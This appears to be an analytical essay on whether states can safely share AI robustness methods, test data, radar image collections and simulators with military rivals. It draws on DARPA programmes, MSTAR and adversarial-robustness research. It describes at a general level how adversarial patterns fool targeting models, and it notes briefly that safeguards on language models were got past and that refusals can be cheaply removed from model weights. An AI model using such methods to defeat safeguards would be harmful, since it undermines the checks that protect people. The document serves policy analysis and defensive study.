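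Radar is closer still to military use. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) tested eight models on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of vehicle published by the American defence research agency DARPA. All eight were accurate on unaltered images, but an established attack that used knowledge of a model's internals fooled them between 60 and 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Accurate recognition therefore did not protect any of these models from an opponent who knew its internals and could alter the digital image, which is easier than changing how a real vehicle looks to a radar.

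### What a correlation can tell the giver

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could raise a safety score simply by building a more capable model. A high correlation between safety scores and capability is good evidence that it could. The giver of a safety method wants to know whether handing it over would make the recipient's model more capable, and the correlation cannot answer that. Suppose, for example, that there are two groups of four drone models, and the same engineers add a safety method to every model.

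| | Accuracy of the four models | Safety scores of the same models | Rank correlation | What the method adds to each safety score | What it adds to each accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Group B | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60, 80, 50, 70 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In group A, safety correlates perfectly with capability, but the method adds nothing to capability and would be safe to share on that count. The method makes every drone in group B better at finding tanks, even though safety and capability are unrelated there. Because the method adds the same amount to each model in a group, it changes neither the order of the models nor the correlations.

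A real correlation between safety and capability can arise even if safety methods don't improve capability. Larger models may be both more capable and harder to upset, as in the family of image models. Rich developers may spend heavily on both capability and safety. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten leading models in ten languages, suggests how much such background differences can matter. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average changed the correlation to −0.03. A model that did unusually well on MMLU in one language was not unusually hard to attack in that language. The same adjustment reduced the correlation between MMLU accuracy and a cultural sensitivity score from 0.84 to 0.23.

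Similarly, when Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability also differed in safety between developers. The researchers say that none of this is causal evidence. The negative figure for altered photographs in the 2024 study is further limited because all 63 models had already received adversarial training. Comparing them cannot show what that training does to a model that lacks it.

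Correlations between safety scores and capability are more useful for judging the benefit of sharing than the risk. If a type of failure becomes rarer as models improve, a rival that is already improving its models will probably make fewer such mistakes without help. Ren and colleagues make the same point about research and recommend working on problems that will persist as models grow. The side sharing knowledge would therefore look first at helping with failures that persist as capability improves, such as a model guessing when it should hold back. Whether such help also adds to capability has to be measured separately.

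### Experiments that add a method

To measure that, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the method, keeping everything else the same:

effect on capability = capability with the method − capability without it

*VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same internal design and found that the adversarially trained ones were less accurate on unaltered pictures. If all robustness work were capability work, one would expect them to be more accurate.

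However, the effect of sharing a training method depends on what the recipient already does. Two of the adversarially trained models in the ImageNet data above have the same architecture and size, so their results must differ mostly because of how they were trained. One had an ordinary accuracy of 75.3 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 38.8 per cent, while the other had 79.1 and 53.1 per cent. A recipient that had never used adversarial training might lose ordinary accuracy by adopting it, but one already using the weaker method could improve on both measures by switching to the better one. The giver would therefore need to know the recipient's starting point to predict the effect.

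For language models, *SEDATE* (2026) has the right design. It tests seven models, each with and without a safety method that acts on a chosen set of the model's neurons. The capability tests cover reading in many languages, logical inference, school mathematics, answering questions about a text, and summarising. The earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning training used a similar design.

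The UK AI Security Institute has related evidence about safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its conversations. When its experts got past a system's safeguards, the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards changed what the system would say but left its knowledge much the same. A recipient would therefore lose little by removing them. The institute also found that anyone who has a model's weights, its internal numbers, can remove trained refusals with few resources, and a state would have the weights of the models in its own weapons.

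Calibration is the easiest case to measure. If engineers rescale a model's confidence scores without changing the labels it chooses, its accuracy cannot change. In the earlier example, raising the first drone's stated confidence from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut its Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09, entirely through better calibration. The Brier score is misleading for comparing different models but works well for comparing one model before and after such a correction. An accuracy test would not detect any gain from setting a better confidence threshold.

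Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model can run on a force's equipment. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, worked on radar recognition for small satellites and similar platforms. They note that adversarial training often needs a larger network, which runs more slowly and needs more computation. They trained robust models on MSTAR and on a set of radar ship images, then removed parts of each network while checking that its resistance to attack stayed within a set limit. This made the models up to 18.3 times smaller. A recipient given only the adversarial training might end up with a model too large for its satellites. If the giver also shared the method for shrinking the model, the recipient could put a robust target recogniser into orbit, which is a gain in capability.

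A giver could run an experiment of this kind before deciding. The giver could build a model like the one it thinks the recipient has, train one copy with the method and one without, and compare how often they find tanks and flag ambulances, how well they cope with decoys, and how fast they run on cheap hardware. If the two copies disagreed on 5 per cent of the test pictures, the giver would need about 2,000 pictures to distinguish a one-point difference in accuracy from chance. It would also need several training runs to make sure that the difference did not come from random variation in training. To estimate the capability uplift from this result, the giver would also have to judge how soon the recipient would have found the method on its own and how the recipient's forces would use the improved model.

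## What does a state lose if its rival's AI becomes harder to fool?

If a state helps a rival defend its AI against deception, it gives up a way of defeating that AI in war. As in the earlier camouflage net example, the rival's drones can become more dangerous to the state that helped without scoring any higher on an ordinary test, and some defences lower the score.

### How models are fooled and defended

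An adversarial input is a picture, sound or other signal that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration may be noise too faint for people to notice, or something visible, such as a sticker. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a DARPA official, explains that a sticker designed with knowledge of a model might make the model overlook a tank or mistake the tank for a school bus. These attacks work because a model relies on any pattern in its training pictures that helps predict the label, including faint textures that people ignore. According to *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers often cannot patch these weaknesses as they would a software bug.

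The best-known defence is adversarial training. A program searches for the alteration of each training picture that most misleads the model, and developers then adjust the model to get the altered picture right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

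Here x is a picture and y is its correct label, both drawn from the data D. θ is the model's internal numbers, and f_θ is the model with those numbers. The change δ comes from S, the set of changes the opponent may make. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less weight to the correct label, and E means the average over the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss the opponent can cause for a given model and picture, and the outer minimum picks the model with the lowest average of those losses.

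Suppose one version of a model has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 2.0 on the worst alterations, while another has 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would favour the first version and adversarial training the second.

A model's resistance to being fooled depends heavily on S, the set of changes it is trained to resist. Bartoldson and colleagues let each colour value in a picture change by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. A painted pattern changes part of the picture far more than that, so a model trained to resist faint noise may still be fooled by the pattern.

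Certified defences give a guarantee that adversarial training cannot, because in adversarial training the program may have missed a worse alteration. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains a type of certified defence that limits how fast a model's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose no score can move by more than K per unit of change in the picture, and the "tank" score leads the next highest by m. At worst, the tank score falls by K per unit while the other rises by K, so no change smaller than m/(2K) can alter the label. The drone gets this guarantee from a single run of the model.

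These guarantees cover only small changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) built certified models with billions of parameters and beat earlier work on ImageNet by 8 per cent for changes of size 1. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. A guarantee at size 1 doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of size √3, or about 1.7.

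Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs. Some programs clean up a picture before the model receives it, and others flag pictures that look tampered with. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, also recommends combining data from several sensors. A pattern that hides a tank from a camera may not hide its engine heat from an infrared sensor.

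### What the defences cost

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss is unavoidable in a simple setting. Roughly, a model can become very accurate by adding up many faint clues, but an opponent can reverse each one with a small change. A robust model has to ignore the faint clues and rely on a few strong ones, which are sometimes wrong.

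Recent figures still show this loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The robust models' ordinary accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the pictures and the changes allowed. On ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points. The table gives the most robust model for each of three picture collections, tested against faint noise.

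| Pictures | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under attack | Accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and part of the gap in the table comes from differences in design and training data. The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness has also been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged about 63 per cent ordinary accuracy, compared with about 77 per cent for those published in 2024.

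Searching for the worst alterations also takes a lot of computing. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step takes nine times as much computing with the usual method. Their best model learned from 300 million generated pictures and correctly labelled 74 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack. They projected that larger models and more data would raise this to about 90 per cent at most. People also score about 90 per cent, because around a tenth of the alterations change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. To match people, developers would need about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. A recipient short of computing power would therefore gain more from a finished robust model than from a description of the method.

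### Losing a countermeasure

Counter-AI means military measures that deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI. An invented example shows how a defence can weaken them while making the recipient's drone worse at its ordinary job. Suppose the drone recognises 90 per cent of unpainted tanks, and a defence lowers this to 82 per cent, a drop close to the ImageNet average. The giver has a pattern that hides a tank from the undefended drone in a share q of encounters. The defence makes the pattern useless, so the share of painted tanks that the drone finds rises by

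0.82 − 0.90 × (1 − q) = 0.90q − 0.08

In the table, the recipient sends 100 drones, and each one that gets past the giver's jamming meets one painted tank.

| How often the pattern works | Drones that get past jamming | Tanks found without the defence | Tanks found with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times in 3 | 100 | 30 | 82 |
| 2 times in 3 | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 time in 10 | 100 | 81 | 82 |
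| 1 time in 20 | 100 | 86 | 82 |

In the first row, the recipient finds nearly three times as many tanks with the defence, although its drone would do worse in any peacetime test on unpainted tanks. Sharing the defence fails the separability test because it takes away the giver's ability to defeat the drone. If jamming already stops most drones, the giver loses far fewer extra tanks. If the pattern works less than about one time in eleven, the defence does the recipient more harm than good.

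### Deception compared with other countermeasures

Little public evidence shows that adversarial patterns work well in the field. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, notes that researchers have mostly tested attacks with full access to the model and full control of its input. On a battlefield, a pattern has to work at different distances and angles, and in different light and weather. DARPA's *SABER* programme description adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

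Armed forces also have other ways to defeat AI. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, has examined how cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks could disrupt the data, algorithms and computing behind military AI. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker who can get into the computers around a model will often find a cyberattack more practical than a mathematically designed input. A state that plans to jam its rival's radio links or break into its rival's networks would lose little by sharing adversarial training, which protects against neither.

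The giver would also keep some of its older forms of deception. *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps staff college thesis, treats fooling AI as part of military deception, alongside more traditional methods.

The thesis tested two methods of fooling AI, but only on simulated data. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust models rely on features closer to those that people perceive, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that pictures altered to fool a robust model are more likely to fool people too. Smoke, nets and dummy tanks that would fool a human observer may therefore still fool a drone that uses a robust model. A state that shares assurance knowledge mainly loses the use of patterns that fool only machines. That loss would matter most in a war where drones choose targets with nobody watching.

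### Attacking a model without a copy of it

The giver will rarely have a copy of the recipient's model, so it would have to develop a pattern on its own model and hope that the pattern also works on the recipient's. Patterns often work across models to some extent, because models trained on similar pictures pick up similar faint clues. CSET notes that some attacks need little or no access to the victim's system. According to *GARD*, DARPA's description of a research programme on defences, newer attacks need less and less knowledge of the model.

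If a state shares a defence with its rival, the rival's model becomes harder to fool, but the state also learns which defence the rival probably uses. If the state shares a finished model instead, it can practise fooling an exact copy until the rival retrains it.

Knowing how a rival defends its AI is an advantage because many defences fail against an opponent who studies them. RobustBench excludes several types of defence because they often only obstruct the standard search for alterations that fool the model, without making the model much more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that many attacks succeed more often when the attacker uses more computing power, so a defence that passes a test that uses little of it may still fail against a state. Certified defences are an exception because their guarantee holds against any opponent whose alterations stay within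 the allowed limits.

If a state shared a defence that it knew how to beat, it would lose little, but its rival might trust its own drones too much. The state could lose more by sharing a test that exposes weak defences, because the rival could use it to keep only the defences that work.

### What the United States published and what it kept

DARPA has run one programme on defending AI against deception and another on attacking it. The first was GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit. Two years later, DARPA (2021) released a set of tools to the public:

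- Armory, a test harness that runs defences against known attacks;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models;
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing defences against physical patches;
- a collection of broken defences from Google, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, compared this openness to cryptography, where public attempts to break a system help to improve it. The comparison is limited because a good cipher stays secure after publication only if its users keep a key secret, and a robust image model has no such key. The best ImageNet model in the table above loses about 17 points of accuracy under attack, and anyone can download similar models and search for images that fool them.

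FedScoop's *DARPA releases toolbox to test AI against attacks* reported that any researcher could use DARPA's tools, although one purpose was to keep foreign powers out of databases and code that weapons may use. RobustBench counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and offers trained models for download. Even Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published the code for the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Because this material is already public, giving it to a rival would add almost nothing to the rival's capability.

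GARD was due to end in the 2024 fiscal year. DARPA also gave GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them for military use, Turek said. Those adaptations could be much more useful to a rival than the public versions, since they might show which attacks the American armed forces worry about.

SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025, is much more secretive. It pays contractors to develop physical, cyber and electronic attacks on AI, and a government team tries them on real systems. One series of exercises aims to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and another to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. DARPA scores the attacking team with

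ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. With equal weights of one third, an attack with P = 0.5, T = 0.4 and C = 0.3 scores 2.5. If a defence raised P to 0.8, the score would fall to 2.0. It would also fall to 2.0 if P stayed at 0.5 but T rose to 0.7. A shared defence can therefore weaken the giver's own attacks even if it only slows them down, which could matter a great deal in a fast-moving battle.

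DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that the programme was "not interested in defense", though the attackers would give feedback to the teams whose systems they attacked. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA also confirmed that methods for attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were within scope. One contractor, BAE Systems, has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Another, the software company Kitware (2026), is developing physical attacks under a two-year, $4 million contract.

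This contrast does not by itself show that the United States plans to deceive other countries' AI. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, describes the program's purpose as making sure that American troops can trust their own AI. The United States would have reason to keep the weaknesses of its own vehicles secret even if it had no plan to deceive anyone else's. GARD's public tools include attacks as well as defences, so the clearer difference is between the general methods that the United States published and the techniques proven against military systems in realistic conditions, which it protects.

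### When a rival that is easy to fool is a danger

A state might still want its rival's AI to be harder to fool, because deception can cause wrong strikes as well as prevent intended ones. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, gives the example of an AI that mistakes a bus full of passengers for a tank because of a pattern on the bus's side. An armed group that wanted a war could use the same trick to make the rival's drone attack the state's border patrol. The state's own deception could also cause a wrong strike. If it paints a tank to hide it from a drone sent to destroy it, the drone may attack the next most tank-like vehicle, which could be an ambulance.

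One response to these dangers is to share defences that stop drones from attacking false targets but don't help them find hidden ones. Suppose the giver shares a program that flags suspicious pictures, and the recipient's drone holds fire whenever it gets a flag. The drone spares both the painted bus and the painted tank, so the giver keeps its countermeasure. But the recipient could change that rule. If its commanders decided that only an army would paint such patterns, they could send an operator to look at every flagged vehicle, or attack them all, and the program would then help the drones find the giver's tanks.

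The case for sharing is strongest for systems that could start a war by mistake, such as AI that watches for missile launches or guards a disputed border in peacetime. The giver gains little from being able to fool a missile-warning system, because a false alarm could prompt a nuclear attack and a sudden loss of warning could look like the start of one. The case is much weaker for a drone that the recipient would use only in wartime, over a front line with few civilians, against a giver that relies on deception because it lacks jammers and air defences.

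Even where the case for sharing is strong, sharing what is already public would prevent few wrong strikes. Sharing a defence that had held up in exercises like SABER's might prevent many more, but the recipient would also learn which of the giver's attacks it needs to withstand.

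## Can test data, target signatures and simulators be used for training?

Test data is harder to share safely than most testing methods, because the recipient can train on it. A test set and a training set are physically the same thing, a collection of labelled pictures. Suppose there are N pictures x_i with correct labels y_i. To test a model, engineers keep its internal numbers θ fixed and compute its average loss:

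loss(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Engineers train the model by changing θ to make the same quantity as small as possible. An image is a test image only because the engineers kept it out of training. For the basic test in *ATRNet-STAR*, a large collection of radar images of vehicles, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 per cent of the images to training and 30 per cent to testing. A recipient could promise to use a giver's images only for testing, but the giver would have no practical way to check.

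### What the recipient gains

The most obvious gain is that the recipient's model learns to recognize the targets. How much it improves depends on how many images the recipient already has. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time they cut the number of training images by the same proportion. Going from 100 images to 200 would therefore help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a small test set helps most when the recipient has almost no pictures of a vehicle.

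The value of test images for training also depends on the angle they were taken from. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, trained networks on 230 radar images of each of 40 vehicle types and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, the networks identified the vehicle correctly 57 per cent of the time on average. This fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. If the recipient has images only from shallow angles, even a modest test set from a steep angle could be very useful.

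Even if the recipient never trains on the pictures, it can use them to tune its model. It might train ten versions of its drone's model on its own data, keep the one that does best on the giver's pictures, and set the confidence threshold that gives the most hits. The pictures also reveal details of the sensor that took them. Every file in MSTAR, the American radar collection mentioned earlier, begins with a header that gives details of the target, the radar and the image. A giver can remove the header, but the picture still shows how much detail the radar can resolve.

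### The harness without the contents

A test harness avoids much of this problem because its users supply the pictures. The US Air Force published an early one in 2003. As Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, explain, the harness gives a model one radar image at a time, and the model replies with a probability that the image contains a target. The harness then supplies the right answer, so that the model can learn from its mistakes before the next image. The final score is

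(E + (1 − D)) / 2

E is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often a target was present, and D measures how well the model separates targets from everything else. Lower scores are better. The harness includes a training loop, but what a model learns from it depends entirely on the images. The Air Force loaded the harness with what Wise and colleagues call "completely unsequestered data", meaning images it had already released.

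The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a much larger effort, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's briefing slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), limit JATIC to testing AI models, not whole weapons, starting with models that classify pictures or find objects in them. The slides list 11 tools and mark five as already open source, including Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA had released earlier. Access to CDAO's own server required an email address from the US military, the government or certain government-backed research centres.

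Much of the software is nevertheless public:

- Armory's developer kept the JATIC version on the closed server during 2023 because CDAO had not settled its policy. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* then set out a plan to move it to a public site by the end of that year, under the permissive MIT licence.
- MAITE, the library that lets the tools work together, also has an MIT licence. JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* carries the Pentagon's marking for unlimited public release.
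- The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which simulates bad weather and imperfect cameras, has the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

These licences let anyone, including a rival's armed forces, use and change the software, but it comes without a library of military targets. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a tutorial for NRTK, RichardWebster and Veenhuis use one public drone picture in which a model detects people, cars, trucks and a motorcycle. They add haze in 30 steps and find that the model's agreement with its original detections falls almost steadily, reaching zero in thick haze. They then tell users to load their own operational test data. A rival could learn from the tutorial how to run a haze test, but not what an American tank looks like through haze.

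A test harness supplied without data can still help with training. NRTK's documentation lists expanding existing datasets among its uses, and Kitware (2026), which makes the tool, says developers already routinely add altered pictures to training data. RichardWebster and Veenhuis also suggest using NRTK to decide how good a camera needs to be before building it. CDAO advises testers to use results to decide which data to collect next and how to develop the model. A recipient could do all of this with its own pictures, but the tools are already public, so supplying them would add almost nothing to its capability.

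The harness is also limited as a test because its simulated effects may not match real ones. In Kitware's *Validation and Trust*, the developers ask outsiders for real degraded imagery with known sensor and weather details so they can check the simulated effects against it. Without such imagery, a recipient can't be sure that a drone that handles simulated haze will handle real haze.

### MSTAR

The United States publicly released radar images from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), a programme funded by DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The programme used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture and works at night and through cloud. The researchers collected the public images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November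 1996, at a resolution of one foot.

The standard test uses ten types of vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armoured troop carriers and scout vehicles, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. All except the bulldozer are Soviet designs. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target images in the public release, including 2,539 of a geometric test object. Without those, the total is 14,557, the figure that Liu and colleagues give. The programme never released all of its target images.

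MSTAR became the field's standard test, and the US Air Force lists it alongside later collections on its public download site, SDMS's *Available Data*. When Liu and colleagues surveyed the field, more than half of studies on recognising targets in radar images still relied on it. Liu and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, and they list military reconnaissance among the applications of their work. In an earlier paper from the same university, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained eight networks on MSTAR. This is clear evidence that a Chinese military institution used the American data for research, but not that any Chinese weapon contains a model trained on it.

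A model trained on MSTAR would be of little use as a weapon. Networks reach about 99 per cent on MSTAR's standard test, but partly by recognising the background instead of the vehicle. The images of each type of vehicle have a slightly different background, and the same differences appear in the training and test images. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle completely. A network trained on the remaining ground still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

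Li and colleagues measured the same flaw in networks trained on whole images. They divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, replaced these regions with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each region added to the network's score for the right answer. The ground accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total influence, depending on the network. Shaya also cites work in which accuracy fell to 50 to 60 per cent when researchers swapped the backgrounds of the test images. A missile that relied on such a network could fail over ground other than the Alabama and Florida grass.

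The choice of vehicles also limited the damage. A model trained on MSTAR learns to recognise T-72s, which American forces don't take into battle, so the release revealed little about how American vehicles look to radar. If the United States had published similar images of its Abrams tanks, a rival could have started work on recognising the vehicles it would have to fight.

The bigger gain for China was probably in research. For decades, MSTAR gave Chinese engineers real military radar images to practise on, when the alternatives were few and small. They also learned from it how to build their own collection. Liu and colleagues based their choice of targets, scenes and sensor settings on MSTAR's documentation, borrowed the idea of its vehicle classification, and made a geometric test object like the American one. However, researchers everywhere had the same data, and nobody can say how quickly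 Chinese engineers would have collected their own images without it.

### Does the old release still matter?

The Chinese team set out to replace MSTAR with ATRNet-STAR. They used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, and the project took nearly two years. Eight people collected the data over six months, then 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months annotating it. The team reports 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The corrected figure is in the table, and the table's accuracy figures come from Shaya's experiments with a single type of network.

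| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Types of vehicle | 10, mostly military | 40, all civilian |
| Images | 14,557 | 97,375 |
| Backgrounds | Grass | City, factory, woodland, sandstone, bare soil |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |
| Accuracy in familiar conditions | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy with the vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

Networks trained on the larger collection still perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. When Shaya trained the network on open ground and tested it in the city, the factory and the woods, its accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. In the Chinese team's own trials of ten methods, the best reached 33.6 per cent.

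MSTAR now matters much less for developing new methods. ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese collection, is nearly seven times as large, has sharper images and covers far more conditions. But it contains no military vehicles, which MSTAR still supplies, and Liu and colleagues add MSTAR's ten types to their own 40 in one of their tests.

A giver deciding today whether to publish a similar collection would have to consider whose vehicles are in it. China has shown that it can collect radar images of cars and lorries, so a new American set of such images would save it little work. But it can't easily fly a drone around American tanks to image them from every angle with their hatches in known positions. A target signature library of the giver's own forces would therefore produce far more uplift than another general collection.

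### Simulators

An autonomous pilot has to be tested on what it does over a whole flight, so its engineers need a simulator instead of a set of pictures. The simulator works out what the aircraft's sensors would detect, passes this to the pilot program, receives its control movements and calculates what happens next. It also awards points, for example for shooting down an opponent, and takes them away for crashing or hitting a friendly aircraft. If π is the pilot's way of choosing actions and r_t is the number of points at step t, its expected score over a flight of T steps is

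J(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

A tester keeps π fixed and averages its score over many simulated flights. In reinforcement learning, engineers use the same simulator to change π repeatedly to raise J(π). A recipient with a realistic simulator could therefore use it to both test and train its pilot.

The simulator's contents may be even more sensitive. A realistic combat simulator has to include each radar's range, how tightly each missile can turn and how well each jammer works. If those numbers describe the giver's aircraft, the recipient can read them or have its pilot practise against the simulated aircraft millions of times. The giver could leave out the weapons and provide only terrain, weather, other air traffic and radio link failures. The recipient could still test whether its pilot avoids airliners and respects borders. It could also train the pilot to do both, which would mainly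 help prevent accidents but might also make the pilot a better flyer in general.

Making a simulator less accurate protects its secrets but makes its test results unreliable. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes simulated radar images that American researchers built to match part of MSTAR. They used detailed computer models of the vehicles and checked the positions of even small hatches and equipment, because the radar's wavelength is about 3 centimetres. A network trained on real images recognised the vehicles almost perfectly, but one trained only on simulated images did much worse on real ones. If such careful simulation still differs from reality in ways that affect a network's performance, tests on a cruder simulator could easily pass a dangerous model or fail a sound one. The United States released only part of the dataset to the public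 and restricts the full set to government employees and contractors.

Testing needs far fewer runs than training. If an AI pilot succeeds about half the time, 1,000 simulated flights are enough to measure its success rate to within about three percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning often takes millions of flights. A giver could keep the simulator on its own computers, allow the recipient 1,000 flights, and return only the final result of each. This would give the recipient a useful test but very little training. However, the recipient would have to hand over its pilot program, which few armed forces would do for a rival.

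### Testing without handing over the data

The giver could share pictures of civilian vehicles and withhold pictures of its tanks. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a precedent, an American release built around 33 civilian vehicles and 22 radar reflectors. Civilian pictures also help prevent wrong strikes. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten 9 per cent of the time and mistook them for one of the 30 types in nearly 90 per cent of cases. A drone trained on many pictures of tanks from above and none of ambulances could similarly mistake an ambulance for a tank.

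A test on civilian vehicles cannot measure how often the drone confuses a tank with an ambulance unless the recipient adds tanks of its own. The civilian pictures also have some military value. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained first on their civilian vehicles was better at learning to recognise other ground vehicles and aircraft from only five examples of each. A recipient with a few photographs of the giver's tanks could therefore train a model to recognise them better by first training it on the giver's pictures of lorries.

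The giver could supply synthetic images of vehicles that no army owns. These would reveal nothing about its own tanks, and the recipient could still check whether its drone copes with snow or an unfamiliar angle. But the SAMPLE results suggest that a score on simulated radar images may be a poor guide to performance on real ones. Simulating the giver's actual tanks in enough detail to make the test reliable would reveal much of what the giver wanted to protect.

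Lowering the resolution of test images removes detail that a recipient could use for training. At MSTAR's resolution of 0.3 metres, a vehicle 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 270 resolution cells, the smallest patches that the radar can tell apart. At 1 metre, it covers about 25. Liu and colleagues note that vehicles are hard to detect and classify in satellite images with a resolution coarser than 1 metre. Such images are safer to share, but they are a poor test for a drone whose radar produces much sharper ones.

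The pictures could instead stay on a server run by a neutral third party. The recipient would send in its model and receive only a score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a domestic version of this, a new platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A rival's armed forces would need a different host because NIST is an American agency.

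Scores carry too little information about the test pictures for the recipient to reconstruct an image of a tank. A test with 1,000 pictures has 1,001 possible results, from none right to all right, so each score carries at most about 10 bits. Even 100 scores would carry at most about 1,000 bits, less than 1 per cent of the 131,072 bits in a single radar image of 128 by 128 pixels with 8 bits per pixel.

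The recipient could still use the scores for tuning by submitting many versions and keeping the best. This would also make the test less reliable. If it submitted 100 versions that were all really 80 per cent accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the best would score about 83 per cent by luck, and the recipient might think it had found an improvement. The host can limit both problems by allowing only a few submissions a year and replacing the pictures regularly, though replacing them is expensive if each new set means flying a radar over real vehicles.

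The need to trust the host is a bigger obstacle. Whoever runs the server has a copy of the recipient's model and could use it to find patterns that fool the model, or pass the copy to the giver. The recipient might therefore submit an older or weaker version, and the score would then be poor evidence about the drone it actually flies.

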